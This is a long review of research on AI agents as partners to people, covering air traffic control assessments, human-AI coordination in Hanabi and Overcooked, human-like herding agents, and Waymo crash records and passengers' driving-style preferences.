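Tests in 2026 have focused on whether an AI can control traffic competently. Carvell and colleagues adapted the basic course that new British controllers take, including its hidden examination exercises. Instructors watch an AI agent handle three 30-minute simulations, then grade its safety, control of aircraft, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor reads their reports and decides whether the agent passes. To check that instructors could grade consistently, the researchers had at least seven of them independently score each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and others by AI agents. One of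 the agents, Hawk, follows rules that its developers based on expert interviews and training materials. The other, Falcon, uses optimisation to search for efficient routes.

The test rewards working the way a proficient human does, although it does not measure similarity directly. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft safely apart even if the controller says nothing more. An agent that left aircraft on converging paths and always intervened at the last moment might never break the 5-mile limit, but instructors could still fail it for poor technique. They judge the agent against the profession's accepted way of working, so it doesn't need to share any individual's habits.

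*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach, used in an agent called Mallard. Mallard chooses from a library of strategies that experts helped to compile, and checks its plans in a simulation that allows for uncertainty. In preliminary walkthroughs with British controllers, its behaviour appeared to match expert reasoning, and it resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios. Recognising an agent's reasoning in a walkthrough is easier than deciding within seconds whether to act on its advice, so these sessions do not show how controllers would respond to Mallard in heavy traffic.

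## Experiments in which people and AI act together

When a person and an AI both act, each has to work around what the other does. A mismatch then directly hurts the team's performance, whereas a controller who dislikes an adviser's suggestion can reject it. Researchers have studied shared action mainly in games where the partners earn a joint score.

### Private conventions

Partners can often do a joint task equally well in several ways, as long as both choose the same one. For example, two people who meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right. An agent trained through self-play trains only with copies of itself, so it can settle on one way by chance and never learn to work with a partner who chooses another.

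In the card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to play five suits in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and may help each other only with a limited number of hints about a card's colour or number. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. This works well between two such agents, but a person would have no way of guessing it.

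Other agents can't guess such conventions either. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learned agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when paired. This can happen when a strategy depends on several arbitrary choices. With five choices of two options each, two agents that chose independently will agree on all five in only one of 32 pairings on average.

Self-play has produced superhuman players of competitive games, where a false expectation about the other player does less harm than in cooperative ones. In a competitive example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and gets 7 because its human opponent errs. In the cooperative version, it chooses a move that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but gets 1 because its human partner does something else.

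### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, as many times as they can. The five kitchens pose different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks easily collide, one is a ring that they must circle in the same direction, and one is divided by a counter, so neither cook can make a soup alone.

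The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen and used half of the data to clone a typical player. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this clone as its partner. A second clone, built from the other half, simulated a person in tests. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another in a small population of agents that practised together, with copies of the best replacing the worst.

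The agent trained with the clone was rewarded for making soup rather than for imitating people. Unlike human-anchored reinforcement learning, its training did not penalize it for departing from human habits. It learned to work well with people, which may or may not involve acting like them.

Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. Teams with the clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than those with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) or the population agent (p < 0.01). They scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other agents' teams in the remaining two. In some cases, they also outscored pairs of people.

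In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for the person to empty it while the person was filling the other one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would go around in the same direction, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots. It kept to its own route when fetching a soup but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

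Its advantage was smaller with real people than with the simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the other agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated person could not do. We would expect this from the prediction argument, since people can learn to anticipate a strange partner if it is consistent.

The experiment varied what the agents had learned to expect from a partner, not how closely they resembled people. The clone, the most human-like agent, took part only in the simulations, where it usually did better than the self-play agents but worse than the agent trained to work with it. *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* (Nalepka, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work on the same agents and reports that people also coordinated better with an agent trained against a human model than with the model itself. Maia was likewise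 a poor choice for the strong partner's role in chess.

Human data might not have mattered most, however. The clone behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so its partner faced a wider range of situations during training. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but conceded that enough variety might recover most of the lost performance without any model of people.

### A varied population without human data

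Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested that possibility in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first separately trains 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting settings. It keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A final agent then learns to work with all 96 versions, which no longer change. Separate training gives these partners different conventions, and including the earlier versions gives them different levels of skill.

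An invented example shows why this produces a more flexible cook. Suppose two cooks deliver four soups if they go round the ring in the same direction and one if they don't. A cook that always goes clockwise delivers four with a copy of itself, so self-play rewards that habit, but it averages only 2.5 if half of its partners go the other way. A cook that waits to see which way its partner goes might lose a little time and deliver 3.5 with everyone, so training with a mixed group of partners rewards waiting. The partners have to be trained separately for this to work, because agents that train together tend to pick up the same habits.

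The researchers first tested the method with simulated partners. The table gives the average number of soups per game.

| Test partner | Full method | Without earlier versions | With varied network designs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |

Practising with unskilled partners more than doubled the score with the human clone. Also varying the partners' network designs did not improve it further. Increasing the number of self-play agents from 4 to 32 raised the score with the clone from 8.4 to 10.6, but using 128 agents raised it only to 10.8.

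In the experiment with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. They earned ten cents for each soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, which corresponds to about 3.4 soups a game across all partners.

Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent. The t-statistic, which is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, was 7.8 for the comparison with an agent trained with a human clone, 8.2 for one from a population that trained together, and 12.3 for a self-play agent. Values above about 2 are conventionally significant. The clone-trained agent again beat the self-play agent.

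People's preferences were less clear-cut. They preferred the new agent to all the others, but the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (t = 2.0, p = 0.047), although the paper calls it strong. People delivered about as many soups with the clone-trained agent as with the agent from the jointly trained population, but clearly preferred the clone-trained one (p = 0.003). Training with a model of people can therefore make an agent more pleasant to work with even when the team does no better.

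Strouse and colleagues also compared the agents' behaviour with people's. In kitchens with two pots, the new agent divided its use between them slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. But it moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except one, whereas people rarely moved. It had not learned either behaviour by copying people, and its even use of the pots probably resulted from adapting to its partners.

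These results show that an agent can become a good partner in this game without human data, but not that human data are less useful than a variety of training partners, because the comparison favoured the new agent. It practised with 96 partners, while the clone-trained agent practised with one simulated person. That simulated person was built from about a third as much human play per kitchen as in Carroll and colleagues' study. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining human data with varied partners, and cite evidence that training with several human clones makes an agent cope better with unfamiliar simulated partners.

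The short games may also have favoured flexible agents. Each person played with a given agent for no more than a minute in any one kitchen, which left little time to learn its habits. Someone who played with the same inflexible self-play agent for a week would learn to predict its movements.

### Partners with different aims

A varied population of training partners helps only if the partners vary in the ways people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. A person decides to make tomato soup, although onion soup would be the better strategy. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play adds onions anyway, which produces mixed soups that match no order.

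The agent's training partners differed in skill and conventions, but all had learned to pursue the same reward, so none preferred tomatoes. The paper recommends adding partners with a range of preferences, including some that lower the score. Developers can still do this in simulation, but they need some idea of what people might want. An agent that accepted the tomatoes would be following human wishes, even if it didn't cook the way any person does.

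*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) took a more systematic approach to conventions with CoMeDi, a method that trains partners to work badly with one another so that they develop different ways of coordinating. It also guards against partners that do this by deliberately sabotaging the game. In a test with 25 people in the ring kitchen, an agent trained with these partners was the only one of four to score significantly higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The margin was narrow and the result comes from a single kitchen, but an expert human partner is a demanding comparison.

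Later work has combined varied partners with human data or had agents do some of their adapting during the game. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model to generate new partners, starting with simulated agents and then adjusting the model with a small amount of human play. *CooT* (2025) trains a network to adjust to its partner during play, and tests it with people who each cook with seven agents in three kitchens. Human data help determine which partners the finished agent should be ready to work with, but neither approach requires the agent itself to act like a person.

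### Conventions that people already share

In Overcooked, both players see the whole kitchen, so a flexible agent can watch its partner and adjust. Adjusting is harder in Hanabi because the agent also has to work out what its partner's hints mean. Experienced human players rely on shared conventions, which an agent is unlikely to discover by practising with arbitrary partners.

In 2021 Ho Chit Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with two agents, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, which use common human conventions according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). The other agent learned through Other-Play, a form of self-play that discourages arbitrary conventions by changing the colour labels during training. Team scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot and rated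 it better on nearly every measure, including trust and how well they understood it.

Because the scores were similar, team performance alone can't explain the preference. The preference supports the claim that people understand and trust an agent more when it plays by familiar rules, but not the claim that this helps the team. The study also didn't vary similarity to human play by itself. A rule-based agent may be more consistent than a learned one, and people might prefer a consistent partner even if its rules were new to them. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) likewise reports that people regard rule-based agents as better teammates, although learned agents had become slightly more capable. The best rule-based agents averaged 15 points with people, while pairs of people on one Hanabi website averaged 17.

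An agent can also avoid private conventions by having almost no conventions. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models* tested such an agent with people. The agent acts almost entirely on the literal information in the game and doesn't read extra meaning into its partner's behaviour. It would confuse people less than an agent with private conventions, but would also miss much of what an experienced partner was trying to tell it.

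A simpler remedy is to tell people how the agent plays. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) used written instructions to guide agents towards one of two strategies that people commonly use in Hanabi. People coordinated much better with the agents when they knew the instructions. A familiar strategy was not enough; people also needed to know which one to expect. A sentence of explanation helped here, although explanations did little in the studies Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. This may be because people learned the agent's general rule before play and didn't have to evaluate a separate reason for each decision.

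Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, made the most direct use of human similarity. They first combined behaviour cloning with anchored search to model players of different skill levels. They then trained an agent to work well with this model while staying close to human play. During actual games, they added another anchored search to help the agent handle situations its training had not covered.

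They tested it in two large experiments. In one, the agent and human experts each played with a varied group of people they had not practised with, and the agent outperformed the experts. In the other, experts played repeatedly with this agent and with a simpler one, and this agent did better. The simpler one had learned to work with an ordinary human clone, as Carroll and colleagues' agent did.

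The second comparison nearly isolates the value of similarity, because both agents had learned to expect human partners and only one was anchored to human play. But the new agent also had a better model of people and searched ahead during the game, so its greater skill may explain some or all of the difference. Removing only the anchor from the second and third steps would be a cleaner test.

More recent studies have worked on ways to measure how good a partner is. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. In its experiment, 94 people each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. The designers of Piers derived its rules from human play, and Rainbow learned by playing with Piers. This makes it possible to compare an agent that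 resembles people with one trained to play well with such an agent, using a human partner as the standard, though the two agents may also differ in skill.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) replaces live players with stand-ins trained on a large collection of human games, so that researchers can all test agents with the same partners. The stand-ins averaged 22.8 and 20.9 points in the two versions of the challenge, well above the 17 reported for pairs of people on the Hanabi website. The players behind the data may have been unusually good, or the stand-ins may make fewer mistakes than the people they imitate, as the weakest Maia models do. Online records can also be misleading because players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, as *The Hanabi Challenge* notes. The 2025 paper acknowledges that only games with real people can fully validate the stand-ins.

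### An agent that moves like a person

The herding experiments emphasize physical movement more. Two players stand on opposite sides of a large table display, and each controls a "sheepdog". Small animals wander at random and flee when a dog comes near. The players have to drive the animals into a circular pen and keep them there.

Beginners chase whichever animal on their side is furthest from the pen, which rounds up the herd but often fails to keep it contained. Some pairs discover a better method, in which both dogs swing back and forth around the herd to form a moving fence. These pairs contain the animals almost perfectly.

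A few equations can reproduce both kinds of behaviour. The agent picks the animal furthest from the pen among those closer to itself than to its partner, and moves to a point just beyond it, so that the animal flees inwards. The angle θ of the agent around the pen follows

$$\ddot\theta + b\,\dot\theta + \beta\,\dot\theta^3 + \gamma\,\theta^2\dot\theta + \varepsilon\,(\theta-\theta_T) = 0$$

where θ_T is the angle of the chosen animal, ε sets how strongly the agent is drawn towards it, and β and γ limit the size of the movement. (The full model adds a term that links the agent's rhythm to its partner's.) The value of b changes during the game:

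$$\dot b = -\delta\,\big(b - \alpha\,(r_T - r_\Delta)\big)$$

Here r_T is the animal's distance from the centre of the pen, r_Δ is the distance at which the agent treats it as rounded up, and δ and α are constants. If the animal is far away, b becomes positive and acts like friction, so the agent settles at the animal's angle. Once all the animals are close, b becomes negative and small movements grow until β and γ limit them, so the agent swings steadily from side to side. With the published settings, it completes about one swing a second.

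In *Human social motor solutions for human–machine interaction in dynamical task contexts*, Nalepka, Lamb and colleagues (2019) tested the model in virtual reality. Beginners worked with another beginner, a human expert or the agent, and all of them appeared as similar figures. According to the 2025 review, people performed about as well with the agent as with the human expert, and fell into the same rhythms with it as human pairs do. Afterwards, 63 per cent of those who had worked with the agent believed it was a person.

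The agent both moved like a person and used an expert's strategy, so the experiment can't show which made it a good partner. People may also try harder to coordinate with a partner they believe is human.

### Human-like agents as trainers

In *Employing Models of Human Social Motor Behavior for Artificial Agent Trainers*, Rigoli, Nalepka and colleagues (2020) investigated whether people could learn from such an agent. They added small random variations to its movements to make it more human-like, and taught it to circle the herd while its partner was away. They took this strategy from 16 pairs of novices, some of whom had discovered it when one player had to leave to fetch a stray animal. Ten other novices then played with the agent.

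| Measure | Two novices | Novice with agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three tasks | 10 of 16 pairs | 9 of 10 people |
| Average time to finish the basic task (seconds) | 65 | 47 |
| Time spent swinging back and forth in the basic task (%) | 38 | 80 |
| Average time to retrieve a stray animal (seconds) | 10.7 | 8.4 |
| Average time to drive the herd to a new pen (seconds) | 32.5 | 31.7 |

The figures for pairs of novices, apart from the completion rates, cover only the ten pairs that succeeded. Novices working with the agent swung back and forth significantly more and retrieved strays significantly faster, but were no better at driving the herd. Since the agent did half the work, the faster times don't show how much its partners had learned.

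A third experiment tested this by removing the agent after training. Forty novices each practised the basic task with either the agent or a human expert, then did the two harder tasks with another novice who had the same kind of training. The two groups did not differ significantly on these tasks. In each group, 60 per cent of pairs also worked out that one of them could circle the herd while the other fetched a stray, although no trainer had shown them this.

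Rigoli and colleagues describe the groups' performance as equal, but a study of 20 pairs could easily miss a moderate difference. Pairs trained by the agent recovered an average of 1.83 of the three stray animals, compared with 2.26 for pairs trained by a person. The experiment tested whether a human-like agent can replace a human trainer. It did not test whether a trainer needs to be human-like, because no group trained with a skilled agent that moved in an unfamiliar way.

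In *A comparison of dynamical perceptual-motor primitives and deep reinforcement learning*, Rigoli, Patil and colleagues (2022) compared untrained novices with novices trained by human experts, by agents based on the movement model, or by an agent that had learned through reinforcement learning. The model-based agents trained novices as well as human experts did, and people preferred them to the learned agent. Rigoli's doctoral thesis, *Assessing human-like artificial-agents from dynamical models of human perceptual-motor behaviour* (2024), concludes that the learned agents were less human-like and less effective in this kind of interaction and training.

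The 2025 review reports that learned agents like this one outperformed people in simulation, but did significantly worse than either human experts or the model-based agents when playing alongside people. The more human-like agents were thus the better partners despite being less proficient. This is some of the best evidence that similarity can be worth a loss of proficiency.

It still does not isolate the effect of similarity, because an agent that has never practised with people may also have the wrong expectations of them, as the self-play cooks did. The Overcooked experiments show that better training partners can correct this without making an agent copy people. An AI trainer has a further reason to behave like a person, because novices learn partly by copying it and can't copy movements that are too fast or precise for a human hand.

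Later herding experiments used the human movement model to control how the agent moved and reinforcement learning to decide which animal it chased. This division preserved the agent's human-like motion and shortened training. But when the agents had practised only with each other, their choices of animal did not match those of their human partners. Practising with an agent that followed the human-based rules brought their choices closer to those of human novices.

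## Self-driving cars: road records and passengers' preferences

A driver who meets a self-driving car at a junction hasn't agreed to work with it and gets no practice session. Such meetings are now common. Waymo is putting driverless taxis into 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered 170.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by December 2025.

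Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians near a self-driving car need to predict its movements. Its passengers mostly don't, but they have to be content to ride in it.

### Who runs into whom

If people predict what a car will do by asking what they would do in its place, a car that brakes or waits where a person would carry on should often get hit from behind. Early crash records seem to fit this. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites a study of Californian test reports from 2014 to 2017. In most of those crashes, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, usually when it was stopped or nearly stopped. Of the 322 crashes in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025), about 59 per cent were rear-end crashes of some kind. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites earlier work that found automated cars were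 more prone to rear-end crashes when driving themselves than when a person was driving them.

A high share of crashes in which the car is hit from behind can mislead, though, because that share rises when the car avoids other kinds of crashes. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in one of them. A self-driving car that avoids seven of the other nine, but is hit from behind just as often, has three crashes over the same distance. Being hit from behind then accounts for a third of its crashes instead of a tenth.

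Researchers therefore need the rate per mile, which they can calculate only for companies that publish their mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. It excludes motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. The shares in the table are calculated from the paper's counts, and the first two rows cover crashes between two vehicles.

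| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Share of Waymo's crashes (%) | Share of human drivers' crashes (%) | Waymo's rate per mile, human rate = 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit it from behind | 13 | 20 | 11 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| It hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 36 | 29 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 14 | 19 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
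| Single vehicle | 4 | 6 | 13 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| All crashes | 64 | 100 | 100 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

Being hit from behind made up about twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers', but it happened 40 per cent less often per mile. Waymo's cars were hit this way 13 times, compared with about 22 at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true rate could still be equal to the human one. The difference is much clearer for running into the vehicle in front, which Waymo's cars did only twice, where human drivers would have done so about 22 times. The cars' reputation for being hit from behind owes a lot to how rarely they run into the vehicle in front.

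Waymo's own figures are broadly similar. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025. According to Waymo's summary, none of 11 types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers, and injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent rarer. In Phoenix, according to ScienceBlog's account of the study, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind slightly more often than in the human benchmark. On its safety page, Waymo reports 34 front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag went off, compared with 57 expected from human drivers. That 41 per cent reduction is significant but much smaller than the 95 per cent reduction for intersections.

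### Braking and waiting

There is good evidence that automated cars sometimes brake when a person would not. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a September 2026 report, based on American workplace injury data, that test drivers for the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox suffered dozens of injuries in a year. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. San Francisco officials also complained, in a letter quoted by Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023), that automated cars had interfered with traffic and public transport.

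It is harder to tell how often such behaviour leads to a crash. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 53 front-to-rear crashes that they thought a reasonable person might have reported to the police. These involved several companies, and some of the automated cars had a human supervisor. The automated car ran into the vehicle ahead in only three crashes, but the researchers judged that it was, or may have been, the main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes it may have been mainly responsible even though it did not run into anyone. The braking explanation concerns these crashes, which are a small part of the total.

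Jang used federal reports from every company to study the same question without mileage data. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, the automated car hit the other vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it. When both drivers are human, the two numbers are necessarily equal. If abrupt braking caused some of these crashes, the ratio would overstate how well automated cars avoid the vehicle in front. Jang found no sign of this, because automated cars were stationary at impact in 52 per cent of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven cars in the same position.

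That check detects waiting better than sharp braking, because a car that brakes sharply and is hit from behind before it stops will be reported as moving. In rear-end crashes, more of the automated cars than the human-driven ones were moving. In other kinds of crash, the automated cars were stationary far more often, in 65 per cent of sideswipes compared with 6 per cent, for instance. This could mean that they wait where a person would go, or that they had detected a hazard and stopped, as a good driver would.

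### What the crash reports leave out

Crash reports record what the cars did, but not whether an ordinary driver would have braked at the same point. To find that out, researchers would need data from the seconds before each crash and from similar moments when nobody crashed.

Waymo also drives on a different mix of roads from most people. Nearly half of its crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published the mileage on each kind of road, so Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for this. Their San Francisco figures for human drivers include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. It is also unknown whether more cars normally follow close behind a Waymo than behind other cars.

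Differences in reporting also make it hard to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report any physical contact, while people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* points out that Waymo has to report significant crashes even if its car was standing still. In about 41 per cent of the crashes on Waymo's safety page, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

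Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by excluding crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported, which removed 78 per cent of all crashes and a similar share of front-to-rear crashes. They consider their choices cautious, but if they had kept nine more cases in which someone hit a driverless Waymo from behind, the rate would have matched the human rate.

The reports are least reliable on fault because the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was the automated car, the model agreed only seven times. Jang attributes this to how the companies describe the crashes, and so used the contact data for the main result. Comparisons of injuries have a different bias, because about half the driverless Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' sample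 had nobody inside who could be hurt.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has since made its cars drive more like people. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said in Bindley's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed to do this to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. For example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a delivery van blocking the lane, as a person would. They also hesitate less, pass closer to obstacles and overtake more quickly, according to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025).

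*Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* had made a general argument for this kind of change in 2018. It reasoned that if all the people nearby consistently behave in a certain way, an automated car probably should too, because they may know something its sensors have missed. In the paper's user study, people were surprisingly willing to tolerate the mistakes such a car might make. But a car that follows this rule will also copy bad habits wherever they are common.

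Bindley's examples include some of these habits. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and moments later changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno pulled over another Waymo after an illegal U-turn. One resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop sign, although the company says its cars are designed to stop fully. These anecdotes don't show which behaviour Waymo intended. The U-turn could have been an error, such as failing to detect a sign.

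Driving more like a human does not immediately make a self-driving car easier to predict, because people first have to get used to the change. A pedestrian told Bindley that he was caught off guard when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. He would probably have expected this from a human driver, since many do it, but San Franciscans had spent years learning that Waymo's cars hang back.

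Critics worry more about safety. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, argues that the change weakens the main argument for having such cars, and Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* predicts that insurers will watch closely. Later incidents have added to the unease. Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) describes how a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road outside a school in Santa Monica. The child was not seriously hurt. The column also mentions recalls for driving into flooded roads and construction zones. None of these problems is clearly connected to assertive driving.

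No published crash study isolates the effect of the new style. Waymo told Bindley that over 100 million miles, its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but this figure combines cautious and assertive driving. Teoh and colleagues' data end in December 2024, and Waymo drove roughly 120 million more miles in the following year. Comparing crash rates on the same streets before and after each software change would test both the critics' fears and the braking explanation. If hesitation had been causing rear-end crashes, they should have become rarer per mile.

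### Would you want it to drive like you?

The obvious proposal is that a self-driving car should drive the way its passenger does. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in a simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile course with tasks such as merging, changing lanes and turning at lights. They later returned as passengers and went through some of the same situations in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell them that any of the driving was theirs. They also changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out jerky steering that might have given it away.

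The researchers scored each drive for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to other cars and the speed in turns. Passengers preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). But the preference varied with the situation and was significant in only two of the four tests. In another test, which involved changing lanes around a slowing car, several people had left more room than even the defensive car did, and participants on average preferred a *less* defensive style than their own. One participant, not knowing that the driving was their own, complained that the car had left "more than I would have probably".

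Participants also rated how similar each style was to their own driving. In each test, between 80 and 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46 and 67 per cent were wrong about which one that was. They still did better than chance, since guessing among four styles would be wrong 75 per cent of the time. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they thought was their own. The defensiveness of the style they thought was their own correlated at only 0.40 with that of their real style. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive.

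This result has other possible explanations. People gave both ratings in the same interview, so, as with the air traffic controllers, liking a style may have made it seem more like their own. Their driving in the simulator may also not have been typical. The simulator had no motion, which makes speed harder to judge, and nobody can get hurt in it, so people may have driven less carefully than they do on the road. If so, the defensive style could have been closer to their everyday driving than the recording was, and they would have been less mistaken about themselves than they seem.

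*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a later simulator study of steering, also found that only some participants preferred a style like their own. The majority preferred a passive style that adapted to the surrounding traffic. Participants had difficulty telling the styles apart, which limits what a close match could achieve. The car's style made more difference to defensive drivers than to aggressive ones. Drivers who scored high for anxiety were less relaxed and trusted the automation less overall, so a rider's temperament can affect trust regardless of how closely the car's style matches their own.

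In a survey, 352 people were asked how they drove and how a self-driving car should drive. Most wanted the car to drive like them, but less aggressively. This differs slightly from Basu and colleagues' result, because the respondents wanted a milder style than the one they *believed* they had. But they were imagining the ride, and people who like the idea of a cautious car may lose patience with it in traffic.

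Some people do want a familiar style. In a 2018 simulator study, Franziska Hartwich and colleagues found that younger drivers preferred automated driving that resembled their own, while older drivers preferred an unfamiliar style. This makes sense if some older people have changed their driving to allow for slower reactions, because they don't need a car to make the same allowances.

### Whose driving to copy

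"Driving like a human" can mean driving like a typical person, like the passenger, or the way the passenger wants to be driven. Other road users would benefit most from a car that drives like a typical person, because they don't know who is inside. The anchored cars that collided less with recorded drivers in simulation were human-like in this sense, because they had learned from many people's driving. Passengers seem to care more that the car drives the way they want, which is often more carefully than they drive themselves.

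A developer can't learn that wish from a recording of the passenger driving. Basu and colleagues point out that people can show how they drive but may be unable to show how they want to be driven. The developer could instead ask passengers to compare rides, or let them adjust one setting, such as the distance to the car in front. The personal models of air traffic controllers had a related problem, because what people did on a few occasions was a poor guide to the advice they would like.

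One of Bindley's interviewees rolls through stop signs when she thinks it is safe. She would like Waymos to do the same, because she doesn't want to be stuck behind one that stops completely on an empty street. But she doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk, so she wouldn't want them to do it if they had to decide when it was safe.

Passengers' wishes can also change. A regular rider told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because she had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car. She now takes them there, even though they sometimes pass so close to other cars that it startles her. The 2024 steering study suggests that people may become comfortable with more aggressive driving as they come to trust the technology.

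A private car could perhaps follow its owner's wishes within safe limits. A taxi that changed its driving style for every rider would be harder for other road users to predict, because the taxis look identical and people outside can't see who has booked each one.
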